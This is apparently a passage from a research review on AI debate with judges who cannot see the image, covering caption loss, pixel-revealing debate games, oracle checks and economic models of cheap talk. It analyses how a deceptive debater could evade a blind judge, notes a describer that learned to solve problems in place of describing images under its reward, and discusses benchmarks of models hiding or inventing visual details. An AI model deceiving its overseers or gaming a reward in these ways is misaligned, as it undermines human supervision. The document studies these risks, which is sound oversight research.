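Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeingEye*, paired a smaller describer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a text-only reasoner, Qwen3-8B. The describer can crop the image and run text recognition, and the reasoner can request more detail from it, for up to three rounds. The pair scored 60.8 percent on MMMU, compared with 48.3 percent for the describer alone.

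Zhang and colleagues also claim to beat the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which they report at 51.6 percent. That baseline looks too low. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.0 percent for the same model on the same validation set. Prompts and scoring programs can shift results by several points, but a 17-point gap makes the claim hard to believe.

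In Gou and colleagues' system, RAPID, Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a description of the image and a tentative solution, and Qwen3-8B reads both and answers without being able to ask follow-up questions. RAPID scored 64.7 percent on MMMU and 76.1 percent on MathVista, compared with 57.3 and 70.3 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. Its average over seven benchmarks was 53.2 percent, lower than those of two sighted models also built on Qwen3-8B, Keye-VL-8B (58.6 percent) and InternVL3.5-8B (60.3 percent).

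The remaining gap of five to seven points depends on more than what the descriptions lost. The sighted models and RAPID's describer had different multimodal training, which could have widened or narrowed the gap. The tentative solution probably narrowed it, especially since the reasoner's instructions are to repeat that solution unless it has enough evidence that the solution is wrong.

During training, Gou and colleagues rewarded the describer whenever a text-only model answered correctly from the description without seeing the tentative solution, but the describer increasingly solved the problem instead of describing the image. They added a penalty for outputs that contained no description, which mostly worked. In a manual check of 400 outputs from the trained model, 19 were still not valid descriptions, and the automatic check had missed five of them. One worked out the circumference of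 a circle and presented the derivation as a description.

This doesn't reduce accuracy when the describer is cooperating, but it means a high score doesn't prove that the description conveyed the image. The reader may only have accepted the describer's conclusion.

### What descriptions leave out

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss more directly. It has 657 images, each with about 50 multiple-choice questions, excluding those that a text-only model could answer without the image. A vision-language model describes each image without knowing the questions. Qwen2.5-72B then answers them from the description alone, and may reply that the description doesn't contain the answer.

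The questions are easy for a model that can look. GPT-5 got close to 98 percent right from the images, but Qwen2.5-72B got about 9 points fewer from GPT-5's descriptions. The loss depended on the kind of image and much more on the describer:

| Points lost with descriptions by | Product pages | Documents | Everyday photographs | Robotics scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
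| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

LLaVA-OneVision, one of Adhikari and Lapata's debaters, answered roughly 89 percent of these questions correctly when it looked at the image itself. Qwen2.5-72B answered only about 57 percent correctly from LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions. Qwen2.5-72B may have misread some good descriptions, but it did far better with GPT-5's, so most of the loss seems to come from details that LLaVA-OneVision could see but didn't write down.

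Yang and colleagues attribute the losses on photographs and documents to descriptions that leave out spatial relations, fine attributes and details of document structure. The document questions cover charts, tables and diagrams, and some photograph questions ask for counts. The results are averaged with those for other questions, so they don't show whether charts are harder to describe than scenes with many things to count.

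Human descriptions often omit position too. *DetailMaster* (2025), which tests image generators on long prompts, compares the captions in two existing datasets with a detailed list of what each image contains. The captions lacked 93 percent of the listed locations of characters and 68 percent of the relationships between entities. These figures suggest that a general caption of the canal photograph would probably not mention which umbrella is underneath. They don't measure how many questions would become unanswerable, because a caption writer has no reason to record every position.

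Captions can leave out small details that matter. *Read Before You Use* (2026) examines AI systems that store past images as captions. Of 245 stored items that originally contained enough information to answer a question, only 61 percent still did when GPT-4o-mini's captions replaced the images, and 67 percent did when Qwen3-VL-4B's captions replaced them. In one case, the captions mentioned a whiteboard calendar but not that some of the dates were crossed out, and the question depended on those marks.

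Longer descriptions help only up to a point. In Yang and colleagues' tests, replacing captions of about 20 words with descriptions of more than 300 words raised accuracy by about 34 points. Making the descriptions roughly 50% longer added less than half a point.

### Descriptions written for a particular question

A debater knows the question before it describes anything, which should help. *SeeingEye* includes a picture of a church and a question about the animal on a poster. The describer's first description mentioned a church building but no animal. It then cropped the image to the poster and found a person holding a dove.

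But including the question in the request helped Gou and colleagues' describer only after special training. Before that, it did better when simply asked to describe the image in detail. They suspect this is because models are trained much more on ordinary captions. After they trained the describer on each kind of request, the question-specific version averaged 53.2 percent and the general one 51.1. Nearly all of the improvement came from three mathematics benchmarks, where the gain was 4 to 5.5 points. On the other four, including MMMU, the two versions were within half a point of each other.

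Telling the describer what kinds of detail matter, without giving it the question, can lower scores. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of categories such as color, layout and position, it filled in the list like a form, and its score on documents fell from about 90 to 72.

The reader can also ask follow-up questions to get a missing detail. In *Be My Eyes*, these added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, but the describer also took over giving the final answer in that version, so the questions may not account for the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues report a much larger gain on MMMU-Pro, from 34.2 percent with one round to 44.6 percent with three, and label both scores as coming from the screenshot version of the benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper, however, 44.6 percent is the score on the standard version and 33.3 percent is the screenshot score. If the three-round score comes from the easier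 standard version, the apparent gain may have little to do with follow-up questions.

### Grading from captions that people wrote

Text-only models judged answers about images before any of these systems existed. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, and used text-only GPT-4 to grade its answers. GPT-4 received human-written captions and a list of the objects with their positions instead of the image. According to *FLEUR* (2024), text-only GPT-4 had already written LLaVA's training instructions from the same kind of material, using captions and object positions in the COCO image dataset.

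GPT-4 could not see the image, but it could reasonably trust the description because the annotators had no stake in which answer won. If LLaVA said a dog was to the left of a car but the coordinates showed it on the right, GPT-4 had good reason to lower the answer's score.

The weakness, again, is that the descriptions can omit things. If LLaVA mentioned a bicycle that appeared in neither the captions nor the object list, GPT-4 couldn't tell whether LLaVA had invented it or the annotators had skipped it. A grader that penalizes every unlisted object will mark down correct details the annotators missed, but it will miss hallucinations if it accepts them all.

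Some evaluations still give the grader a description instead of the image, even though models that can see are now available. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a grader on several benchmarks. It gives GPT-4o the image on LLaVA-Bench, but on MMHal-Bench, a test for hallucination, it provides a human-written reference answer and a list of the image's contents taken from human annotations.

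### A reference score for honest descriptions

These experiments suggest adding a fourth score to the three in the gap-recovered formula. Let H be the judge's accuracy after reading an honest description, with S its accuracy with the image and P its accuracy after a debate, as before. The debate's shortfall then splits into two parts:

S − P = (S − H) + (H − P)

The first part is what a judge loses by relying on an honest but imperfect description. The second is any further loss from hearing two opposed accounts instead. For GPT-4o on MMMU-Pro, S is 56.7 and H is 48.3, using the single-turn result. If GPT-4o scored 40 percent as a blind debate judge on the same questions, 8.4 points of its shortfall would come from relying on a description and 8.3 points from the debate.

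H is an estimate for one describer and one reader, so a debate could score higher than H. Two debaters may mention a detail that a single describer left out, which would make H − P negative. A better describer would also raise H, as the difference between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision suggests. Both models in the *Be My Eyes* example are well behind the models of 2026.

None of these systems provides a measurement of H − P when the describer is trying to deceive. In the plant example, a describer defending the wrong answer could have written that the species probably grows in dry meadows, and the reasoner would have had no more reason to doubt this than to doubt the remark about water. Enough false clues like this could make a judge do worse than if it had read only the question.

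## Judges who can check part of the evidence

Some experiments let the judge see a small part of the image, as the earliest test of debate with AI systems did. Others let the judge use another model to check whether a claim is true.

### Four or six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Two programs see the digit and the judge does not. At the start, one program claims the correct digit and the other claims a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has four or six. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, which make up the handwriting. Neither program can alter a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit can choose pixels that suit its claim. If it claims that a 4 is a 9, it can reveal pixels from the strokes that the two digits share.

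The judge is an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It scores each of the ten digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins. A search algorithm, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves. Before each move, it tried 10,000 lines of play and used the judge to evaluate them, so both sides played close to the best possible game against this judge.

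| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column of percentages shows how often the judge identifies the digit, and the other two show how often the honest debater wins.

The debate and no-debate scores are more comparable than they first appear, even though the judge in the last column chooses between two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for every possible lie, and counted the image as a loss if any lie worked. On a fixed set of pixels, the correct digit outscores all nine wrong ones exactly when the classifier picks it from all ten.

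Making the liar commit to a digit raised the honest debater's win rate by 14.5 percentage points when six pixels were revealed and by 25.5 when four were. If the liar has claimed that a 4 is a 9, the honest debater can look for pixels that distinguish the two. Without a commitment, the liar can wait and choose whichever wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble. Adhikari and Lapata's debaters committed to an answer but could still change what they said they saw, as the two Molmo models did with the hospital map.

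The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could disprove an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Debaters who can only quote from a story have the same trouble proving that the story never mentions something.

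Random pixels are a weak comparison, though. A single helpful program that picked the most informative pixels would also beat them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. It also doesn't show what happens when debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that Kovařík later trained an image classifier through debate.

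### The same game with a single advocate

A later forum post describes an experiment that compares debate with consultancy in a similar game. The judge sees four of the 36 cells in each image. The images are handwritten digits, clothing or small color photographs. Each dataset comes in an ordinary version and one altered to remove the simplest statistical clues.

With four random cells of a digit, the judge was right 60.6 percent of the time. A helper then searched for the four cells that made the judge most confident in the answer a second classifier gave from the whole image. With those cells, the judge's accuracy rose to 99.2 percent. On the photographs, it rose from 39.3 to 70.2 percent, almost as high as the second classifier's 70.9 percent.

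There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, and a helper that tries enough of them may find a set that makes the judge give almost any answer. A dishonest helper could use the same search that led the judge to the right answer. The judge's success therefore doesn't show that four cells contain nearly all the information in the image.

In consultancy, the consultant names an answer and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. It is not rewarded for being correct. The experimenters used quantilization to vary how hard it searched. In this method, an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. Against a judge trained only on random cells, the consultant's answers became less accurate as it searched harder, by 3.1 to 22.8 percent across the six dataset versions. Accuracy under debate hardly changed. With the search at full strength,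 accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 percent higher under debate than under consultancy.

But debate was never more than 2.9 percent ahead of a consultant who could not select cells. Such a consultant in effect averages the judge's opinion over many random sets of cells. The experimenters conclude that the opponent mostly kept the first debater from exploiting the judge's quirks, and added little of the power predicted by the mathematical argument for debate.

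The experimenters also trained judges on the evidence that each protocol actually produced. On the digits, when these judges saw only the cells and not the debaters' claims, consultancy reached 95.8 percent and the best form of debate 92.3 percent. A judge trained on an advocate's selections can apparently learn to allow for how the evidence was chosen. Information about which debater revealed each cell also helps. When a similar judge was trained without it, the result for debate fell from 92.3 percent to 87.0.

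The consultant in this game has fewer ways to mislead than one in a text experiment. It picks its own answer rather than having to defend a wrong one half the time, and every cell it reveals is genuine. The results give reason to doubt that competition always helps, but they don't show that a judge can safely rely on one advocate who describes a picture in words.

### How one pixel can test many claims

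Irving and colleagues also designed a game in which the debaters use words. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third person, the judge, has to decide which it is. The debaters may say anything and may draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal only one pixel during the debate. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random.

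A pixel is almost no evidence of whether an animal is a cat, but Bob can use it as a threat. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, the judge can take the claim as true. The threat therefore applies to every statement Alice makes about color, even though Bob can reveal only one pixel.

Letting Bob choose which claim the judge checks works much better than having the judge check one at random. If Alice makes 20 claims and one is false, a random check catches the lie 5 percent of the time. Bob can see the photograph, so he knows which claim to choose, and the judge catches the lie every time.

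The debaters still have to turn their disagreement into one about a pixel. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice correctly says that the photograph shows a cat and that the center of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, can't admit that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below, so there should be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob then has to explain those pixels too, and each new explanation commits him to more facts about the image, until he makes a claim that Alice can disprove by revealing one pixel.

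The umbrella question would suit this game. A debater who says the blue umbrella is under the black one can name a blue point and a black point just above it. An opponent who denies either color risks being caught if the judge checks that point. An opponent who accepts both colors has to explain the black point some other way, perhaps as part of a coat, and then make claims about the coat's outline. The game would suit the question of whether a painting shows hierarchical scale less well, because both debaters could agree on the color of every pixel and still disagree about the answer.

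The method also depends on the debaters seeing the picture accurately. A debater who misreads it might waste its pixel disputing a true claim, or leave a false one unchallenged, which the judge would count as agreement. People rarely make such mistakes when looking at a cat, but the 7-billion-parameter models in Adhikari and Lapata's debates often did.

The evidence that the game works with people is anecdotal. Irving and colleagues built a website for it and played informally. They report that lying is "extremely difficult" once the players know how to play, and that the honest player usually wins. They don't report accuracy or the number of games or players, and they left formal tests to future work. The 88.9 percent figure comes from the digit game, which has no verbal descriptions.

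### Questions to a model that has read the text

In the cat-and-dog game, a debater who knows the facts chooses what the judge checks. In a small 2026 experiment, also described in a forum post, the judge made that choice instead and became less accurate.

The experimenter had a language model write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, with their politics, history and unresolved problems. Since the places don't exist, no judge could know about them from training. Each of the 106 questions required combining several facts and came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a trade blockade strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's.

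Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge had only the transcript, but it could question an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The judge could ask only whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the oracle could answer yes, no or not addressed.

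With three debates per question, each judge heard 318. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | — |

For the larger judge, two questions raised the number of wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 30, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The smaller judge's results are less certain, because chance could explain the increases with one and five questions. The zero in the last column comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 1.9 percent of the time would make no errors in 39 debates nearly half the time, so the zero doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

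The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle and wrongly with it, and found two main causes. About 60 percent of the larger judge's cases began with the judge asking about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater and the oracle answering no. In one, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute. The oracle answered no when it should have answered that the text didn't address this, and the honest debater lost credibility.

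In about 80 percent of its cases, the smaller judge asked the oracle about a true statement by the dishonest debater that had little to do with the question. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as support for the dishonest debater's conclusion.

A judge that weighed the oracle's answers correctly would not become less accurate on average, because it could always ignore them. Suppose a judge has read the debate and is 98 percent sure that Alice is right. It asks about one of her claims and the oracle answers no. If the oracle says no to 10 percent of the claims made by debaters who are right and 50 percent of those made by debaters who are wrong, then:

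P(Alice is right | no) = (0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.50) ≈ 0.91

The judge should still side with Alice. If it switches sides, it has given one weak signal more weight than the whole debate. Checking could raise the larger judge's accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot, because that judge was already right 98 percent of the time.

That 98 percent is surprising for a judge that knew nothing about the places, and it probably overstates how well a judge can do without evidence. In the one exchange the experimenter reprints, the dishonest debater admits that the country's iron output came to exceed its earlier bronze output and that the country's rival lost toll revenue. It disputes only what these facts mean. The judge would have had a harder time with a debater that invented a drop in iron output. The experiment also has no question-only baseline, so the wording of the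 answers may have given some of them away. In the blockade example, the correct answer includes specific figures and the wrong one has none.

An opponent who invents facts would give the oracle more false claims to catch. The study is therefore better evidence that judges misuse fact checks than that fact checks are harmful. A useful follow-up would let the debaters choose the questions for the oracle, as they choose the pixel in the cat-and-dog game. The honest debater would have an incentive to pick a claim that was false and important to the other side's case.

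A similar arrangement for images would need a vision model as the oracle. The judge could ask it whether the blue umbrella is under the black one. The usefulness of this arrangement would depend on how reliably vision models can tell true statements about a picture from false ones.

### Errors that judges miss with the image in front of them

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) measured this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. (This is not the Khan who worked on the hidden-passage debates.) They took 600 questions about images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini write a good answer to each. Gemini then rewrote the answers to include one deliberate error, such as placing a book on top of a table instead of under it, calling a red car blue, or describing a statue that isn't in the park. People checked that each error was real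 but not too obvious.

The models graded these answers with the image available, in three ways. They scored one answer at a time, scored the altered answer with the good one as a reference, or chose the better of the two. The ranges cover the four models and several styles of prompt:

| Task | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Score one answer | 25–48% |
| Score with a correct answer as reference | 15–22% |
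| Choose between the correct and altered answers | 12–23% |

The abstract mentions failure rates above 50 percent, but those come from a separate test in which the models graded generated pictures.

When the models scored answers one at a time, they had the most trouble with errors about what is directly visible (objects, attributes and positions) and errors about context and meaning. The umbrella question belongs to the first group. More reasoning improved the scoring of single answers about images but generally made comparisons between two answers worse.

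The detection rates may also be too high. For single answers, *Seeing Isn't Believing* counts an error as missed only if the score stays the same, but scores often changed after harmless edits too, such as a paraphrase. With the simplest prompt, Gemini's score changed for 68 percent of the answers with real errors and for 57 percent of those with harmless edits. Some of the apparent detections are therefore probably due to unstable scoring. These figures don't show whether the scores went up or down, so the models may be better at noticing errors than the 11-point difference suggests.

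Comparisons have a similar problem. When two answers were equally good, the models still favored one 77 to 88 percent of the time. A judge that does this will pick a winner in a debate even when it has no basis for choosing.

Choosing between two answers is the task most similar to judging a debate, but it is easier in one way. The correct and altered answers are nearly identical, so the judge can compare the texts to find where they disagree, then look at that part of the image. Two debaters describing the same photograph will differ in many small ways, most of which don't matter. But a debater can also tell the judge exactly what its opponent got wrong, and these models had no such help.

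Sometimes a model mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. This was more common with single answers than with comparisons, and accounted for only a small share of the failures. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' judges read a correct rebuttal of a logic puzzle and ruled against it anyway.

A vision model with error rates like these would be a risky oracle for a blind judge, because in the fictional-world study a few wrong answers from the oracle were enough to overturn correct verdicts.

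### Directing a judge to the evidence

A judge that misses an error in a whole picture may notice it when someone points to the right place. *Debate with Images*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, applies this idea to detecting deception. Several models take opposite sides on a case, and each has to back up what it claims with specific evidence from the image.

The paper distinguishes deception from ordinary mistakes. A deceptive model has understood the image but hides an important fact, exaggerates what it can see, or invents a detail. To test for this, the researchers built MM-DeceptionBench, a set of image-based situations designed to elicit deception. In their summary for general readers, they claim that the debates help reveal misleading answers that a single AI judge may miss.

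Detecting deception is a different task from choosing the right answer to a question about a picture, because the judge has to decide what the model knew as well as what the picture shows. Adhikari and Lapata's judge only had to pick the correct answer. Success at detecting deception would therefore not show that a judge could settle the umbrella question.

*iMAD* also tells its debaters to "justify from the image", but a judge can catch an object that a debater has invented only if it looks at the image too. The judge in *Seeing Before Agreeing* does look at the image, but it must choose one of the answers from the debate, so it can't correct an error that all the debaters share.

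Software could cut out the region of the image that a debater points to and show the judge only that piece. If a debater falsely claims that a bench has a park's name on it, a crop of the bench would show that it has no inscription. A crop is much easier to interpret than a pixel. Concealment is harder to deal with, because a debater who wants to hide something will not point to it. The opponent would have to notice the omission and ask for a crop of what was left out.

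## Why a verified quotation and an image description give the judge different evidence

The table compares what the judge receives and what it can check in the main experiments.

| Design | What the judge receives | What it can check | Can it expose a false factual claim? | Roles | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage (Khan and colleagues) | Question, arguments, marked quotations | Whether the quoted words are in the story | Yes, if a debater quotes a line that contradicts it | Assigned | 76%, against 48% from the question alone |
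| MMMU with the image (Kenton and colleagues) | Question, image, arguments | Anything it can make out in the image | Yes, if it looks and notices | Assigned | No significant difference from answering directly |
| Blind judge (Adhikari and Lapata) | Question, arguments, two descriptions | Whether a debater contradicts itself or common knowledge | Only if the claim causes such a contradiction | Sincere | About 59%; question-only accuracy unknown |
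| Honest description (Huang and colleagues, MMMU-Pro) | One description from a cooperating model | Whether the description makes sense | Rarely, but the describer has no reason to lie | Cooperative | 48.3%, against 29.4% from the question alone |
| Six pixels of a digit (Irving and colleagues) | Six genuine pixels | The pixels | Yes, if a pixel contradicts it | Assigned | 88.9%, against 59.4% with random pixels |
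| Fictional places with an oracle | Arguments, yes-or-no answers | The claims it asks about | Yes, if it asks and the oracle is right | Assigned | 9.4% wrong with two questions, against 1.9% with none |

The percentages can't be used to rank the designs, because the judges and questions differ from row to row. But the blind-judge design is the only one in which debaters dispute facts and the judge has only the debaters' words to settle the dispute. Economists have studied communication with and without verifiable evidence since the early 1980s, usually with a seller or an adviser in place of the debater.

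### Evidence that a speaker can withhold but not forge

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. The seller may be vague or stay silent but can't lie. For example, a diamond seller might guarantee the stone's weight in writing, so that a buyer who finds it lighter can return it. One might expect the seller of a poor product to stay silent so that buyers assume it is average.

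Grossman shows that this doesn't work on a buyer who reasons carefully. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller states that it contains at least six, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and gotten a better price. If the seller says nothing, the box is probably empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

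Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman discloses everything if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when he is withholding data. Milgrom calls this a persuasion game and suggests that such games could also model courtroom battles.

Like Milgrom's salesman, a consultant with verified quotations can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. If a decisive line supported every right answer, the judge could reject any consultant who failed to quote one. But some right answers depend on inference, and a consultant with a word limit may overlook the best line or have no room for it. The judge therefore can't detect withholding reliably, and in Khan and colleagues' human test, consultants defending wrong answers often withheld evidence and still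 convinced the judge.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who can make any claim without penalty to a receiver who can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. It can still convey information if the two parties want roughly the same thing, but the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

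*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's game theory course at MIT (2024) gives a numerical example. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 0.1 higher than the truth. The receiver can't believe an exact report, because the sender would inflate it. The most the receiver can learn from a single message is whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the sender wanted a number at least 0.25 higher than the truth, the receiver would learn nothing from the message.

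A debater assigned an answer to defend is a more extreme case, because its goal is the same verdict whatever the image shows. Wolitzky lists this among the situations in which cheap talk conveys nothing. If some description of the photograph made the judge more likely to choose the debater's answer, the debater would give that description for every photograph, so the judge would learn nothing from it about this one.

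### What an opponent adds

An opponent can make up for a judge's ignorance when the evidence is verifiable. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what each party wants. If the decision-maker lacks this knowledge, competition isn't generally enough to bring out the facts unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

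Debaters fit this exception because a line in the story that hurts one of them usually helps the other. The judge doesn't have to guess what one debater is leaving out if the other can quote it. But the other debater has to find the line, and most of the human judges' mistakes in Khan and colleagues' debates involved an honest debater who chose quotations badly.

With cheap talk, the value of a second speaker depends on what the speakers want. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) model a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If experts with opposite biases can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

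This is weaker support for holding debates before a blind judge than it seems, because the experts in this kind of model want a decision that is only somewhat off from the best one. A doctor who prefers slightly high doses still doesn't want to prescribe a lethal one, so the dose the doctor recommends depends on the patient, whereas a debater with an assigned answer argues for it however wrong it is.

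If both debaters see the image and one wins exactly when the other loses, then in theory adding the second debater doesn't help the judge either. The judge can't see the photograph, so its verdict depends only on what the debaters write, and they play the same game whether the blue umbrella is under the black one or beside it. By the minimax theorem, such a game has a single value when both sides play as well as possible. Debater A therefore wins equally often in both cases, and a judge that starts at even odds will be right half the time. This assumes that lying carries no penalty and that both debaters play perfectly, which no current model does.

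*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) has a more hopeful result for questions with more than one dimension. Suppose a city is deciding how much to spend on roads and how much on schools. One adviser always wants more for roads, and the other always wants more for schools. The city can ask the roads adviser about schools and the schools adviser about roads, since neither has a reason to lie about the other's budget. Together, two advisers like these can reveal everything, however strong their biases.

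A photograph has many dimensions, but the judge makes only one decision. The theorem, as Wolitzky presents it, excludes advisers whose biases lie along the same line, as they do for two debaters arguing for opposite answers. Even for the city, the method can fail if the two budgets have a fixed total, because the roads adviser would then understate the schools' needs so that more money is left for roads. Wolitzky attributes this objection to Ambrus and Takahashi.

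Another option is to punish both speakers when they disagree. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the receiver responds to conflicting reports with an action that both senders dislike, so neither gains by lying if the other is honest. A zero-sum debate can't use this threat, because a verdict that hurts one debater helps the other. An experimenter could change the rules to penalize both debaters whenever their descriptions conflict. But this would punish an honest debater for its opponent's misreadings, and the two could avoid the penalty by agreeing on a false description. Wolitzky doubts that this kind of arrangement is robust.

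### A worked example with the umbrellas

The theory assumes that debaters know the truth and lie perfectly, but real models misread images, and their mistakes can leave traces in what they write.

Suppose debater A claims that the blue umbrella is under the black one, debater B claims that the two are side by side, and one of them is right. The judge starts at even odds. It compares each debater's premises with that debater's own description, as Adhikari and Lapata's judge did. A's premises fit A's description, but B's premises don't fit B's.

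Assume that a correct debater is consistent 80 percent of the time and a mistaken one 60 percent of the time, independently of each other. If A is right, the chance of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If B is right, it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. By Bayes' rule:

P(A is right | A consistent, B not) = (0.5 × 0.32) / (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.73

The ratio of the two chances, 0.32/0.12 or about 2.7, is called the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the evidence favors A.

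The check is less useful over many debates than this one case suggests. Exactly one debater is consistent in 44 percent of debates. In the other 56 percent, either both debaters are consistent or neither is, and the judge has to guess. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore 32 + 56/2 = 60 percent. Adhikari and Lapata's judge scored 59 percent, but the match is a coincidence because the consistency rates used here are invented.

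If B is a liar who is as consistent as an honest debater, the chance of the same pattern is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whichever debater is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the judge's belief stays at 50 percent. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged.

A liar might be more careful than an honest debater. Suppose liars are consistent 90 percent of the time and honest debaters 80 percent. If A is consistent and B is not, the probability of that pattern is 0.08 if A is right and 0.18 if B is right, so the judge's belief in A should fall to 31 percent. A judge that still trusted the more consistent debater would be right in only 45 percent of all debates.

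The same calculation applies to quotations. Suppose the debater with the right answer finds a strong supporting line in 70 percent of stories, while the debater with the wrong answer finds one in 30 percent of them. If A has such a line and B doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.09, or about 5.4, and the judge's belief in A rises to 84 percent.

These numbers are invented too, but the text limits how much they can change. With practice, a debater on the wrong side may get better at finding misleading lines, but it can't add any to the story. A debater describing an image has no similar limit on how consistent it can make a false description.

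### Debaters who make mistakes and debaters who want to win

Adhikari and Lapata's sincere debaters were closer to the 80 and 60 percent case. A model that has misread the umbrellas may describe the scene differently a second time without detecting the inconsistency, as the two Molmo models did with the hospital map.

Training the debaters to win would probably make consistency a weaker cue. If a blind judge penalized contradictions, debaters would learn to avoid them whether their answers were right or wrong. Honest debaters would become more consistent too, but the cue only helps if they remain more consistent than dishonest ones. If both were consistent 95 percent of the time, the judge could not use consistency to tell them apart.

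In the self-play experiment on QuALITY, training debaters to win made them quote the story much more, and a program verified those quotations. Without that verification, training to win would reward any description that sounded convincing.

Adhikari and Lapata didn't train their debaters to win, so their results don't test this prediction. The results fit the view that a blind judge can learn something from sincere models that make mistakes, but it is hard to know how much without a question-only baseline. They are much weaker evidence that the judge could supervise a model trying to deceive it.

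How much a judge can learn depends on how skillfully a model defends a wrong answer, as well as on whether the model was assigned that answer or is sincere. A model assigned a false answer may defend it badly, and then its mistakes would help the judge just as a sincere model's do. A sincere model heavily trained to persuade might defend its misreading so well that the judge can't find any flaw.

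### Whether lies are harder to keep up under questioning

A defender of debate could reply that lying is harder than telling the truth. An honest debater can look at the photograph to answer a new question, while a liar has to invent an answer that fits everything it has already claimed, so each question gives it another chance to contradict itself. If it falsely claims that the blue umbrella is under the black one, it may have to make up who is holding each umbrella, which one hides part of the other, and where their handles are.

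*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who incurs a cost kC(t′, t) for lying, where t is the truth, t′ is the claim, and k scales the cost. The cost rises faster as the claim moves further from the truth. When k is zero, the model is Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk. As k grows very large, the sender comes close to telling the truth.

In between, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. A sender who told the truth would seem worse than it was, because the receiver would discount its claim too. The receiver can still work out the exact truth about senders at the low end of the scale. But senders near the top can't exaggerate much before reaching the highest possible claim, so many of them make the same claims and the receiver can't tell them apart.

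A judge may therefore learn something even if debaters have only a moderate incentive not to lie. Kartik lists three things that can discourage lying: the chance of a later check, such as a tax audit; the effort of falsifying information; and people's dislike of lying. He also cites experiments in which people revealed more than cheap-talk theory predicts.

These deterrents to lying may not apply to a debater trained to win. No one checks the image after the verdict unless experimenters add audits, and training may remove any reluctance to lie. Keeping a story straight still takes effort, but probably less than for a person, because the model can reread the whole transcript before each answer. It can also describe the real photograph accurately and change only the position of the umbrellas, which leaves few opportunities for contradiction.

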